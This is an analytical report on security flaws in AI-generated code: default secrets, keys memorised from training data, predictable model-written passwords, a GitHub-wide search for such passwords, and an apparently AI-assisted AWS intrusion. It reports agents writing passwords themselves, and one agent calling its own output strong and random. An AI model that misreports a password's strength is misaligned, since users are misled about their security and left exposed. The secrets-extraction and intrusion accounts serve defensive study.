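These studies partly support the observation about SQL injection. SQL injection made up 3.1% of the JavaScript weaknesses that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found, far less than hard-coded credentials, but in Python each made up 7.2%. In real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, *WildCode Revisited* found likely SQL injection in 61 of the 970 that involved database code, or about 6%, although the paper gives the rate as 3.93%. The flaw was therefore already uncommon in ordinary use before the models in the 2025 study existed.

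The academic studies mainly recorded where a credential was, while the 2025 study recorded whether it was predictable. Morkonda and colleagues recommend moving secrets from source code to separate configuration files that only the necessary developers can read. This protects a secret if the source code leaks, but it doesn't protect "supersecretkey", which an outsider can guess without reading any file. Invicti found some of its examples in such configuration files.

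### Real keys memorised from training text

Besides stock secrets, which belong to nobody in particular, a model can reproduce a real key that a developer published by mistake and that ended up in the training text. The harm then falls on the key's owner, who may never have used the model.

The early evidence comes from code completion tools, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types. For *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), researchers removed credentials from public files on GitHub and let the tools fill the gaps. Copilot produced 2,702 plausible secrets in 8,127 suggestions, and 200 of them (7%) matched strings that were on GitHub. Only two keys were confirmed to work, and both were example keys from the documentation of Stripe, a payments company.

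Those tools are long out of date, but newer models can do the same. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows six keys for DeepSeek's and Google's services. GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one, Claude Haiku 4.5 two and Qwen3-27B three. All six had matches in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try the keys on the live services, so it is unknown whether any still worked. They present the six as examples and do not report how often this happens.

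The paper treats the GitHub matches as evidence of a leak. A match is good evidence that the model did not make up the string, since a long random string would almost never match by chance. It is weaker evidence that the string was somebody's private key, because people also copy sample keys from project to project, as the Stripe case shows. The number of repositories containing the string would help distinguish leaks from samples, since a key in one abandoned project is probably a leak, while one in hundreds of unrelated projects is more likely a sample.

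The same team showed that small models can memorise random-looking keys when trained on them directly. It trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 of its own keys from each of five services. When the team took each model's most likely continuation, the models returned between 28 and 44 of every 100 keys on average. This is weak evidence of how often models memorise keys in ordinary training, where each key is a tiny part of an enormous text and developers may remove keys beforehand, as Granite's developers did.

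Repetition in the training text makes memorisation more likely, so models should reproduce someone's real key far less often than a stock value.

### Telling placeholders from live keys

*WildCode Revisited* describes an attempt to separate the two kinds of string automatically. The researchers searched for labels such as "CLIENT_SECRET" in 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code, and found 1,380 conversations with something that looked like a key. Many of these strings were placeholders that the model had left for the user to replace.

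To sort them, the team trained a small classifier on 100,000 artificial strings. Half imitated real keys, and the other half were obvious placeholders such as "insert_your_key". The classifier used 43 measurable features of each string, and the two most important were how many digits it contained and its entropy. Entropy calculated from a single string usually means

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. "supersecretkey" has 14 characters and four of them are e, which gives about 2.95 bits per character, and it has no digits. A random string of 32 characters drawn from 0–9 and a–f typically has about 3.7 bits per character, and about 60% of its characters are digits. The gap in entropy is modest, so it helps to use both features.

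The classifier was right 99.7% of the time on artificial test strings but did much worse on the real conversations. It kept 209 of the 1,380. The researchers read these and found real secrets in only 111, so about half were false alarms. The paper does not report a similar check of the rejected conversations, so the number of real secrets the classifier missed is unknown.

In 84 of the 111 conversations with real secrets, about three quarters, the user had pasted the key into the chat. These 84 contained only 34 different keys because some users pasted the same one repeatedly. The other 27 conversations are not necessarily cases of memorisation, since the team attributed a key to the user only if the model's output was similar enough to the user's text. Some of the keys still worked, so the researchers did not publish them.

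The classifier is poorly suited to finding default credentials. It looks for strings that resemble machine-made keys, so it would probably discard "supersecretkey" as a placeholder even if an application used it to sign every login token. It could also mistake a weak but random-looking password written by a model for a strong one, because entropy calculated from a string's characters doesn't measure how hard the string is to guess.

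### Limits of the 5.7% figure

The 5.7% describes unmodified code from the models. A developer might replace the secrets before putting an application online, and hosting services let operators set a secret outside the code, which can override the one in the files. No one has counted how many deployed applications still use a stock value, so the figure can't be read as the share of AI-written websites that are open to attack.

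The figure also counts every application that contains the string anywhere, though some may use it only in a test or example file and others may sign their tokens with it. It leaves out applications with other stock secrets, and Invicti found many of those, so the share of applications with some predictable secret is probably well above 5.7%.

The study also doesn't compare these applications with ones written by people. Since the values come from human code, human beginners may leave them in place just as often as models do. The study does support the claim that each model has its own most common values.

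The company also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells a scanner that tests running applications, and after the study it added checks for common secrets, logins and page addresses in generated applications. Its researcher found that static analysis gave mostly false alarms, while Sonar, which sells static analysis, concluded that generated code needs it. Each conclusion favours the product of the company that reached it. But counting "supersecretkey" requires little judgement, and the company behind the study published all the applications, so anyone can repeat the count.

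SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports on a separate analysis that found 434 exploitable flaws in AI-generated applications. Secrets exposure was among the most common kinds. It usually means that outsiders can read a secret, even a strong one, so the analysis doesn't confirm the finding about stock values.

### Replacing the stock value

The most direct fix is to create the secrets during installation. A short program gets random data from the operating system, for example 32 bytes (256 bits), and saves it in a configuration file that stays on that machine. Each installation then has a different secret, so a list of common values is useless. Applications distributed as ready-made images also need to create the secret at installation, because one created while building the image would be the same in every copy. The program should not use a model to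 generate the random value, since models' choices may be predictable.

The second fix is for the application to refuse to start while a default remains. Many programs instead fall back on a built-in secret if the operator has not set one, which hides the problem. It is safer to have no built-in secret and to stop with an error message if the setting is empty. A check against a list of known defaults adds some protection when somebody copies a value from an example file, but it will miss any phrase that isn't on the list. Either check makes a stock secret fail visibly, as Amazon's sample key already does.

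An application can also avoid default logins by starting with no accounts and asking the person who installs it to choose the first administrator's password. Developers who need sample accounts for testing can keep them in a separate script that the public version never runs.

Changing the model or the prompt is less dependable. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried three ways of prompting for safer code and retrained four of the five models on secure examples. Retraining worked best overall, but no method removed the weaknesses for every model and task. The retraining result may also be too favourable, because the examples were secure solutions to the same ten tasks used in the test. The two fixes inside the application do not depend on which model wrote the code, and a developer can ask a model to write both.

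## How guessable model-written passwords are

A reviewer can easily spot "supersecretkey" in a settings file, but will probably leave a 16-character mix of letters, digits and symbols alone because it looks like a password manager generated it. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes tests from February 2026 of whether such passwords are as random as they look when a model writes them.

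### Fifty requests for a password

The researchers sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to each model 50 times, each time in a new conversation so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The coding agent that wrote their test scripts had set the temperature to 0.7, a common value, and the researchers didn't notice at first.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 distinct passwords out of 50. One of them appeared 18 times, three appeared twice, and the other 26 appeared once. Six characters were in all 50 passwords, while most letters of the alphabet were in none. No password used the same character twice. A random 16-character password avoids repeats only about 16% of the time, so it is not plausible that all 50 did so by chance. Irregular suggests that Claude avoids repeated characters because they look less random.

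GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password. GPT-5.2 usually offered several at once, so Irregular analysed the first one in each answer. Of those 50 passwords, 49 were distinct, as were all 50 of Gemini's. But nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter, and 41 of Gemini's shared a first letter, ignoring case, although Irregular's text gives Gemini's share as almost half.

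Fifty answers to one prompt are a small sample, but other tests gave similar results. *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026), a Sky News report republished by the radio station Gaydio, describes another 50 passwords that Irregular got from Claude. Only 23 were distinct, and the most common password, which was not the same as in the first sample, appeared 10 times. When Sky News ran its own test of Claude, the first password began with the same six characters as that one.

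GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets in code, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most repetitive, with 35% of its passwords distinct. Irregular's figure was 60%, but from a smaller sample, where repeats are less likely. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password, though its passwords shared many fragments. One Llama model put the same six-character sequence in 96% of its passwords.

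### From 98 bits to 27

Irregular estimated the entropy of each position in the password separately. It used the same formula as for the characters of a single string, but with p(c) as the share of the 50 passwords that have character c in that position. If a secure random generator chooses evenly among, for example, 70 characters (52 letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols), each has a probability of 1/70, and the formula gives log₂ 70, or 6.13 bits per position. A password of 16 independently chosen characters then has about 98 bits.

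Claude's first characters were much less even. Of the 50 passwords, 26 began with the same capital letter, nine with a second letter and seven with a third. Four more letters began two passwords each. The entropy of the first character is therefore

0.52 log₂(1/0.52) + 0.18 log₂(1/0.18) + 0.14 log₂(1/0.14) + 4 × 0.04 log₂(1/0.04) ≈ 2.08 bits

Repeating this for every position and adding the results gave about 27 bits for the whole password. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* reports 2.08 bits for every character, which would total 33 bits, but the average is about 1.7 bits per character.

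A uniformly random 27-bit value takes at most 134 million guesses, which Irregular says an ordinary computer can make in seconds. This assumes that the attacker has stolen the server's scrambled copy of the password and can test guesses against it offline, and that the scrambling is simple. A login page that locks an account after a few failures would prevent that many guesses.

### Reading the probabilities from GPT-5.2

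The second method needs only one password, because it uses the model's probabilities. OpenAI's API can return the five most probable tokens at each step, with their probabilities. In GPT-5.2's passwords a token is basically one character, so the probabilities show directly how uncertain the model was about each character.

Irregular estimated the entropy of a 20-character model-written password from the probabilities the model gave each character. For the first character, the most likely letter had a probability of 46.3%, and all characters outside the top five had 18.7% combined. Irregular counted that 18.7% as a single option and got 2.19 bits. Most later characters had less than one bit, so they were easier to guess than a coin flip. At the fifteenth position, the model gave one digit a probability of 99.7%. The 20 characters totaled about 20 bits, or roughly a million guesses, while a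 random password of that length has more than 120 bits.

Treating the remainder as one option makes the estimate too low. If the 18.7% were spread evenly over the other 65 characters, the first position would have about 3.3 bits. The correction is smaller at positions where the model was more certain. The estimate also covers only one sequence of characters. Each probability depends on the characters already written, so another password from the same model could give a different total. Even an error of 10 bits would leave the password far from 120 bits.

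### Why 27 bits flatters the result

Adding up the entropy of each character position overestimates the entropy of Claude's passwords, because it treats the characters as independent. Of the 26 passwords that began with the most common first letter, 18 were identical. The sum therefore allows for many combinations that the model would almost never write.

Entropy is also an average over all the passwords, whereas an attacker starts with the most common one. If 27 bits described an even choice, the first guess would succeed once in 134 million attempts. Against Claude's 50 passwords, the best first guess succeeds 36% of the time. Cryptographers measure this with min-entropy, which depends only on the most probable value:

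log₂(1/0.36) ≈ 1.5 bits

With 50 samples, the true share of the most common password could plausibly be between about 24% and 50%, which would put the min-entropy between one and two bits. Limiting login attempts gives little protection here, because any limit has to allow at least one guess.

The 36% applies only to this model, prompt and temperature. A different request can change the most common password, as it did in the sample in the Sky News report, and a coding agent's long context may change it again when the agent needs a database password. The attacker also has to suspect that a model wrote the password and guess which model. No single password dominated for GPT-5.2, so the estimate of about 20 bits is a better measure of how guessable its passwords are than the chance that a first guess succeeds.

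### What strength meters measure

Irregular ran one of Claude's passwords through several strength meters. The password manager KeePass rated it at around 100 bits, and zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take "centuries". A checker that Sky News used estimated 129 million trillion years to crack a Claude password.

These ratings would be about right if a random generator had produced the same strings. A meter scores one password at a time, without the 49 others that would reveal the pattern. It checks the length, the kinds of characters, and whether the string contains dictionary words or familiar formats. If it finds no such words or formats, it scores the characters as if they were random, which the string alone can't show. A meter could check passwords against a list of a model's most common ones, but the list would miss variations and would need updating for each new model.

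In an earlier test, Alexey Antonov, a data scientist at the security company Kaspersky, generated 1,000 passwords with models including ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and rated them with a machine-learning program (Kaspersky, 2025). The program rated 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's as too weak. One reason was that between 26% and 32% of each model's passwords lacked a digit or a special character. Another was that DeepSeek and Llama sometimes wrote passwords with fewer than 12 characters.

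Kaspersky sells a password manager, which its press release recommends, and it doesn't explain how its test program sets the pass mark. It found that 33% of ChatGPT's passwords failed, but that doesn't mean the other 67% were safe. Those passwords passed a test of how they looked, as Claude's did with KeePass.

### Temperature and other attempted fixes

Irregular requested ten more passwords from Opus 4.6 at a temperature of 1.0, the maximum Anthropic allows for Claude. The most common password from the original 50 appeared twice, and two others had also appeared in that set. At a temperature of 0, all ten were the most common password. Ten passwords are too few to show that a temperature of 1.0 made no difference, but they show that it didn't stop the model from repeating passwords.

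Gu, De and colleagues (*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, 2026) tested open models at higher temperatures. They asked the models for random numbers, which are simpler than passwords because the right distribution is known exactly. The numbers always failed statistical tests of randomness at temperatures from 0 to 2. They still failed at temperatures up to 10, where the models also often stopped answering in the requested format.

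The bias may come largely from the training a model gets after it learns to predict text. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit, it gave one digit a probability of 66%, while the base model, which lacks that later training, gave no digit more than 14%. Irregular attributes the bias to the prediction of likely text itself, which is probably only part of the explanation.

Telling a model to avoid its favourite doesn't help much either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. People usually ask for passwords in separate requests, and asking for many values at once works only slightly better. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models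 on 15 distributions. With separate requests, 10 of the models matched none of the distributions. When each model wrote its values in one batch, the median pass rate was 7%.

Models do much better when the prompt includes a random number. Gu and colleagues found that larger models could reliably use one to choose evenly among several options. But software that can supply a random number can also create the password without the model.

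### When agents use a random generator

A coding agent can run a standard command that takes random data from the operating system and prints a strong password. Irregular asked several agents for a password and recorded whether they ran such a command or wrote the password themselves.

| Agent and model | "Please generate a password" | "Please suggest a password" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Usually wrote it | Not reported |
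| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Usually ran a generator | Wrote it |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Mixed; wrote it several times | Not reported |
| Gemini CLI, mostly Gemini 3 Flash | Usually ran a generator | Wrote it |

Irregular gives no counts for these tests, so "usually" could mean quite different rates. Even at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a password itself and described it in its reasoning as strong and random. Opus 4.5 reasoned that the request was too simple to need a tool, but didn't tell the user this.

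The difference between "generate" and "suggest" matters because users don't choose such words carefully. In tests by Spira and colleagues, wording had a similar effect on web searches. Often the user doesn't mention a password at all. In Irregular's tests, agents asked to set up a "secure" MariaDB database often used a properly random password. When the request left out "secure" and a later one asked for a root user, the account with full control, some agents wrote the password themselves. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, also wrote its own password when it registered an account on a website.

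Agents also put these values directly into code. One wrote a web service with a built-in fallback access key whose last 24 characters alternate between digits and letters. A random 24-character string of the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f would start with a digit and alternate this way about once in 36 million tries. GitGuardian has since found passwords in public code that appear to come from models.

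The problem is older than these agents. In August 2024, Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* reported that ChatGPT wrote "random" passwords as text, although it could have run code to generate them. Claude first gave a proper answer, then wrote the passwords itself when the question changed slightly. When asked for a program to generate passwords, both used Python's `random` module instead of its `secrets` module, which is designed for that purpose. Trail of Bits says that `random` is seeded from the system time, so an attacker could recreate its passwords. Python normally seeds it with random data from the operating system, so the risk is smaller, but Python's documentation still warns against using the module for security.

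Running code can also give predictable results. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python to pick random digits, the programs often returned the same few values, probably because each run started from the same fixed state. Telling the models to start the generator from the current time helped, though Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. An attacker could guess the time, so the operating system's random source is the better choice for passwords.

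Irregular advises agent developers to block or replace passwords that a model writes. It treats written instructions in a project's files as a secondary safeguard, which is sensible because the wording of a request matters so much. It also recommends replacing any existing password that a model may have written.

A random password can still leak through an agent. Gemini 3 Pro warned users not to rely on its password because servers had processed it. Irregular argues that this warning misrepresents the risk, since the real problem is predictability. GitGuardian counts both predictability and exposure as problems, because the model's provider receives the password and the agent may log it. An installation program that creates the password without showing it to the model avoids both.

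Opus 4.6 ran a generator more often than Opus 4.5, so agents may be improving, but nobody seems to have published the same test on the newer models that have replaced both. Without tools, later models still choose predictably. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 Flash to inspect one of four servers, chosen with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. In 1,024 separate calls, it picked one of the servers about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this and targeted that server would succeed in 99.9% of attempts, compared with 75% if the choice were random. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (August 2026) found that random strings written by models still favour some characters over others.

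## The search for model-written passwords on GitHub

Irregular suggested that the patterns that make model-written passwords easy to guess might also show which model wrote them, and so "fingerprint" the code around them. To support this, it searched GitHub for a few character sequences that Claude and Gemini models often use, and found dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions.

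GitGuardian then tested the idea on a much larger scale. Its researcher Gaetan Ferry, whom SecuritySenses names as the study's author, wrote a program that estimates which model produced a password and ran it on 34 million passwords from public code.

### Forty models from eleven providers

Ferry's sample had 8,000 passwords, 200 from each of 40 models. The models came from 11 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the makers of open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Nearly all the models repeated a cycle of capital letter, digit, symbol and lowercase letter, with slight variations.

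Some character sequences were specific to one model, such as the six-character sequence in 65% of a Mistral model's passwords. Many models shared others. One two-character sequence appeared in passwords from 10 of the 11 providers, and a four-character one appeared in passwords from Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models. A shared sequence may show that a model wrote a password, but not which model.

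The patterns in a model's passwords may also depend on how people use it. GitGuardian reports that passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lowercase letter, but 30 of the 50 that Irregular got from Opus 4.6 began with an uppercase letter. The two teams may have used different prompts, settings or versions of Opus, but GitGuardian doesn't report its prompt or temperature. A program trained on answers to one request may therefore do worse on passwords that the same model writes during a coding task.

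### Sorting passwords with a Markov chain

A Markov chain describes a sequence in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. To build one from passwords, a program counts how often each character follows every other character. Ferry built a chain for each selected model, one for each provider or model family, and one for the whole dataset.

A made-up example with two models, X and Y, shows how chains can sort passwords. To keep the example short, the chains record only whether each character is a letter or a digit.

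| Step | Probability for X | Probability for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, then digit | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Letter, then letter | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Digit, then letter | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Digit, then digit | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A password that runs letter, digit, letter, digit, letter has four steps. Their combined probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66 under X's chain and 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.02 under Y's, so the pattern is about 29 times as likely under X. If X and Y were equally likely to have written the password before considering the pattern, the probability that X wrote it is about 97%.

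That 97% is based only on a comparison of X with Y. If a person had typed a password with the same pattern, the program would still name X with 97% confidence, because neither chain describes human passwords. Perplexity helps here because it measures how well the password fits each chain. It is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per step, so a lower value means a better fit. The perplexity is 1.1 under X and 2.6 under Y, compared with 2 for a fair coin.

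Chains like these are crude. The simplest ones use only neighbouring characters, so they can't capture Claude's habit of never repeating a character within a password. The samples are also small. A set of 200 passwords of 16 characters contains 3,000 steps from one character to the next, fewer than the 4,900 pairs that 70 possible characters can form.

### Accuracy on fresh passwords

Ferry tested the chains on a second set of model-written passwords. The chains identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%, compared with 2.5% and 9% for random guessing.

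The program is unreliable for identifying the source of a single password, though. Even when one of the 40 models is known to have written the password, it names the wrong model 45% of the time. It named the right provider only ten percentage points more often than the right model, so many of its errors apparently pointed to a different company.

Accuracy probably differs a lot between models, but GitGuardian doesn't report it by model. Claude Opus 4.6 repeats passwords so often that many of its new ones would be exact copies of ones in the first sample. The GPT-5 models' passwords are more varied, so they should be harder to recognise.

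A long repeated sequence is much stronger evidence than a score from a chain. One Llama model, for example, put the same six-character sequence in nearly all its passwords. About one in 10 billion random 16-character passwords drawn from a set of 70 characters would contain that sequence, so 34 million of them would almost certainly include none. A match would almost certainly not be a coincidence, though somebody could have copied the password from a published example.

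### 34 million passwords from public code

Ferry took 34 million passwords that GitGuardian had found in public GitHub commits between November 2025 and March 2026. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts only 28.65 million new secrets of every kind for all of 2025, so the sample probably includes repeats, or doubtful strings that the annual count filters out.

The study lists three conditions for calling a password model-written:

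1. A chain for one model predicts it with more than 75% confidence.
2. A chain for one provider predicts it with more than 75% confidence.
3. The general chain gives it a perplexity below 100.

Ferry calls the approach conservative, so a password presumably had to meet all three. About 28,000 did, which is 0.08% of the sample.

| Provider | Flagged passwords | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7,951 | 28% |
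| Qwen | 6,643 | 24% |
| Google | 3,184 | 11% |
| OpenAI | 2,812 | 10% |
| Amazon | 2,661 | 9% |
| Mistral | 1,710 | 6% |
| Meta | 1,498 | 5% |
| Cohere | 1,405 | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 182 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 91 | 0.3% |

These counts depend on both how many people use a provider's models and how recognisable those models' passwords are. OpenAI's share may be low because the GPT-5 models vary their passwords more. Amazon's models had nearly the same count as OpenAI's, which would be surprising if the counts reflected only use.

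Ferry left out the eleventh provider, xAI. Its models often built passwords from ordinary words, replacing some letters with digits or symbols and sometimes adding a year at the end. People write weak passwords in the same way, so the xAI chain matched human ones. Leaving xAI out was sensible, but other chains could also match passwords that no model wrote. The xAI errors were easy to see because the passwords looked human. If the Qwen chain matched a random string from a password manager, nobody could spot the error by looking at the string.

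The flagged passwords appeared at a steady average of 1,500 a week. Most were in JSON files, which programs use for settings and data, and many others were in source code and configuration files. About 1,800 of the files were .env files, where developers keep a program's private settings. These held secrets such as encryption keys and passwords for outside services.

Some of the JSON files may be collections of model output, where the passwords don't protect anything. The search would also count copies of the roughly 160 sample passwords that Irregular had published in February 2026.

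### The 41 commits co-signed by Claude

The passwords attributed to Anthropic's models appeared in 8,700 commits, 41 of which named Claude as a co-author. GitGuardian says 41 seems low because the co-author line is optional and Claude adds it only when it makes the commit itself. According to Anthropic's settings page for Claude Code, its coding agent, the line is on by default and users can switch it off.

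Other evidence suggests that commit records miss much of Claude's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. In 36% of the projects that contained Claude's configuration files, it found no sign of Claude in the commits from the same period.

But missing signatures can't explain the whole result. According to GitGuardian's annual report, Claude co-signed 0.4% of all the public commits the company scanned in 2025, compared with 0.47% of the 8,700 flagged commits. If the flags had nothing to do with Claude, it would still have co-signed about 35 of the flagged commits.

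The annual average also understates the baseline for the months of the search, because co-signed commits grew from 22 in January 2025 to 2.16 million in December. If December had a twelfth of the year's 1.94 billion commits, Claude co-signed about 1.3% of them. At that rate, 8,700 ordinary commits would include about 116 with Claude's signature. Users who switch the signature off lower the share of signed commits both among ordinary commits and among those with passwords, so they don't explain the lack of a difference unless they switch it off more often in commits that contain passwords.

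If Claude Code had written most of these passwords, its signature should be more common among the flagged commits than elsewhere. The published figures fit two explanations. People may have asked Claude for a password in a chat window and pasted it into their code, in which case the commit might not mention Claude, or the chains may have wrongly attributed many of the passwords.

Agents can write passwords into code on their own, as Irregular had already seen in its own tests. GitGuardian takes the 41 commits as confirmation, but they add little to the evidence, because about that many would appear by chance and a person may have supplied the password in a commit that Claude co-signed.

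### How many of the 28,000 are false alarms

People or ordinary password generators presumably created nearly all of the 34 million passwords, so even a tiny false-positive rate (the share of passwords not written by a model that the program wrongly flags) produces many false alarms. The rates below are illustrative.

| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of the 28,000 |
|---|---|---|
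| 0.01% | 3,400 | 12% |
| 0.05% | 17,000 | 61% |
| 0.08% | 27,200 | 97% |

The true false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.08%, or the program would have flagged more passwords than it did. The three conditions are therefore strict by ordinary standards, but false alarms could still make up anywhere from almost none to almost all of the flagged passwords.

The study did not report a false-positive rate. It found that the general chain's "surprise" score was, on average, about half as high for model-written passwords as for random strings and ordinary passwords. That average doesn't show how often a human password happens to fit the chain well, and a rate of 0.05% requires only one such password in 2,000. The 55% and 65% accuracy figures don't show this either, because models wrote every password in that test.

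The perplexity limit is hard to judge because the study doesn't describe how its chain treats pairs of characters that were not in its sample. By the usual definition, a chain that treated 70 characters as equally likely would give every password a perplexity of 70, which is already below 100. A trained chain should give random strings a higher perplexity, but how much higher depends on how it treats unseen pairs.

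GitGuardian's annual report describes reprocessing public GitHub data back to 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. As a simple control, Ferry could run the same three conditions on passwords from that year, where practically every match would be a false alarm. If 30,000 of these passwords produced no matches, the false-alarm rate would very probably be below 0.01%.

When agents make few of the commits, even a good detector can flag mostly human ones. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed agents' signatures from commits and trained programs to recognise the agents' work from what was left. Their best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time. But only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents, because agents had made only 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in the test. The true share could be higher, since some of the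 apparent errors may be agent commits that never had a signature.

Detectors also did poorly on agents that were not in their training data. For Claude Code, one type of detector scored 0.524, where guessing scores 0.5. The password chains may have the same weakness with models outside the original 40, including all those released since. Horikawa and colleagues recommend reporting how many flags are correct at the real base rate, which the password study does not report.

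GitGuardian concludes that the problem "is not widespread". Even if every flag were correct, models would have written only about one in 1,200 of the passwords. The conclusion is more credible because it runs against GitGuardian's commercial interest. The company sells secret detection, and the same post promotes its tool for scanning what coding agents write. SecuritySenses, introducing an interview with Ferry, instead calls the findings a warning for teams that adopt coding agents.

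The true share could be smaller because of false alarms or larger because of missed passwords. The search probably missed many from the GPT-5 models, and it could not count any from xAI's models. Ferry did not estimate how many model-written passwords fail the three conditions, so the 28,000 is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

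## Sample account numbers in the November 2025 AWS intrusion

The cloud security company Sysdig observed a widely reported intrusion into a company's AWS account on 28 November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, concluded from several of the scripts and log entries that the attacker left behind that the attacker had probably used language models throughout.

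### Two hours in the victim's account

The attacker found working test credentials in storage buckets the victim had left public. The buckets held data for AI models, and the attacker had been searching for buckets whose names suggested AI tools. The attacker had administrator access eight minutes after taking the credentials, then collected secrets, logs and internal files, ran AI models at the victim's expense and rented an expensive machine of the kind used to train models. The attack ended after one hour and 51 minutes, when the attacker lost access.

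Brucato and Clark count 19 identities that the attacker used. In AWS, a role is an identity that a user can take on temporarily, and each use of a role opens a session. The 19 identities consist of five users and 14 sessions. The sessions involved only six roles, so the attacker controlled 11 distinct users and roles.

The report's wording is firmer in the conclusion than in the introduction. The introduction says that several indicators "suggest" the use of models to "automate reconnaissance, generate malicious code, and make real-time decisions". The conclusion refers to "hallucinated AWS account IDs" and says the signs "all point to AI-assisted offensive operations".

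### The missing repository

The strongest sign that a model wrote some of the code is a GitHub address in a setup script that the attacker stored in one of the victim's buckets. The script tries to copy a repository of training scripts from an account bearing Anthropic's name. Brucato and Clark report that this repository does not exist, which they say suggests that a model generated the code. A person would normally copy the address from a web page, but a model can assemble a plausible one from familiar parts, as the tests by Spira and colleagues showed.

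The script's comment describes this step as copying the repository "if exists", and the script continues if the copying fails. Whoever wrote it allowed for a wrong address, as a person drafting a template might. But the script then tries to start a training program from the repository's folder, so the training can't work without the repository. Nobody seems to have tested the script, which fits either a model or a careless person as its author.

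The repository could also be private, because GitHub shows outsiders the same error for private and missing repositories. That seems unlikely, since the attacker would have needed access to it. More plausibly, the attacker got the script from somebody else, in which case the address is a clue to that person's methods.

### Account numbers from the manual

The account numbers are the next best sign of AI use. The victim's account belonged to an organisation, which in AWS is a group of accounts managed together. The attacker tried to take on roles in the other accounts, and each such request has to include the target account's number. Some of the failed requests included numbers from outside the organisation: 123456789012, 210987654321 and a third that may belong to a real customer.

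Brucato and Clark call this "consistent with patterns often attributed to AI hallucinations" and offer it as further potential evidence. They describe the first two numbers by their ascending and descending digits, but don't mention that the first is the sample number from the AWS manuals, so nobody had to invent it. AWS's *Examples of policies for delegating access* uses it with 111122223333 to show how one account can give another access. A person who pasted such sample code and forgot to replace the number, or ran a borrowed tool without changing its example settings, would leave the same trace.

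The other number, 210987654321, is the first one reversed. Someone who copied Amazon's example of shared access would have tried 111122223333 instead. But a person or a model that needed a second fake number could easily think of reversing the first.

Brucato and Clark think the attacker had already listed the organisation's real account numbers. A person with that list would gain nothing by adding two obvious dummy numbers, whereas a model might pad a list of targets with examples. But the attacker tried the same three role names in all three outside accounts, as a short script working through a fixed list would. A person may have left sample entries in that list.

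The third number is harder to explain. The attacker may have found it in the victim's access rules, which can list a supplier's account, or in notes on another target. A model could also have made it up.

### A session named "claude-session"

Anyone who takes on an AWS role supplies a free-text session name, which AWS logs. One of the attacker's 14 sessions was named "claude-session". Eleven others were named "explore", "test" or "pwned", which is hacker slang for "taken over". Brucato and Clark list "claude-session" but draw no conclusion from it.

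Attack agents often label their own work. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a wave of attacks since late September 2026 in which usernames and resource names included words such as "pentest" and rising task numbers. Those labels refer to the job, not the model, so they are only a loose parallel to "claude-session".

The attacker also wanted access to Claude. They ran four Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models, and one of the stored files was meant to create credentials for a user named "claude-bedrock-access". The session name may therefore refer to the attacker's target and not to a tool. The published timeline does not date the session, so it could have come before or after the attacker started using the Claude models.

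The name "claude-session" is weaker evidence than the account numbers, which look like a mistake. A person could choose that name to keep track of work done with Claude's help, or to mislead investigators. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, also published by Sysdig, asks how soon attackers will learn to fake such traces.

### Error handling, speed and Serbian comments

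Brucato and Clark make their firmest claim of AI authorship about a Python script of about 50 lines that gave the attacker administrator access. They write that its comments, its "comprehensive exception handling" and the speed with which the attacker produced it strongly suggest that a model wrote it. Exception handling catches errors so that a program can continue. When a step in this script fails, the script usually adds the error message to the results and still runs the remaining steps.

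Models often write error handling like this, but an attacker also has a practical reason to include it. The script ran on the victim's systems and returned its results only at the end, so one uncaught error could have wasted the attempt. Models also learned the habit from human code. Brucato and Clark don't compare the script with attack code from before chatbots, a comparison that would show how unusual its error handling is.

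The attacker uploaded three versions of the script, but Sysdig published only the last. Morin argues that when a person prompts a model during an attack, the changes between versions reveal the prompting, so the two unpublished versions might be better evidence than the published one.

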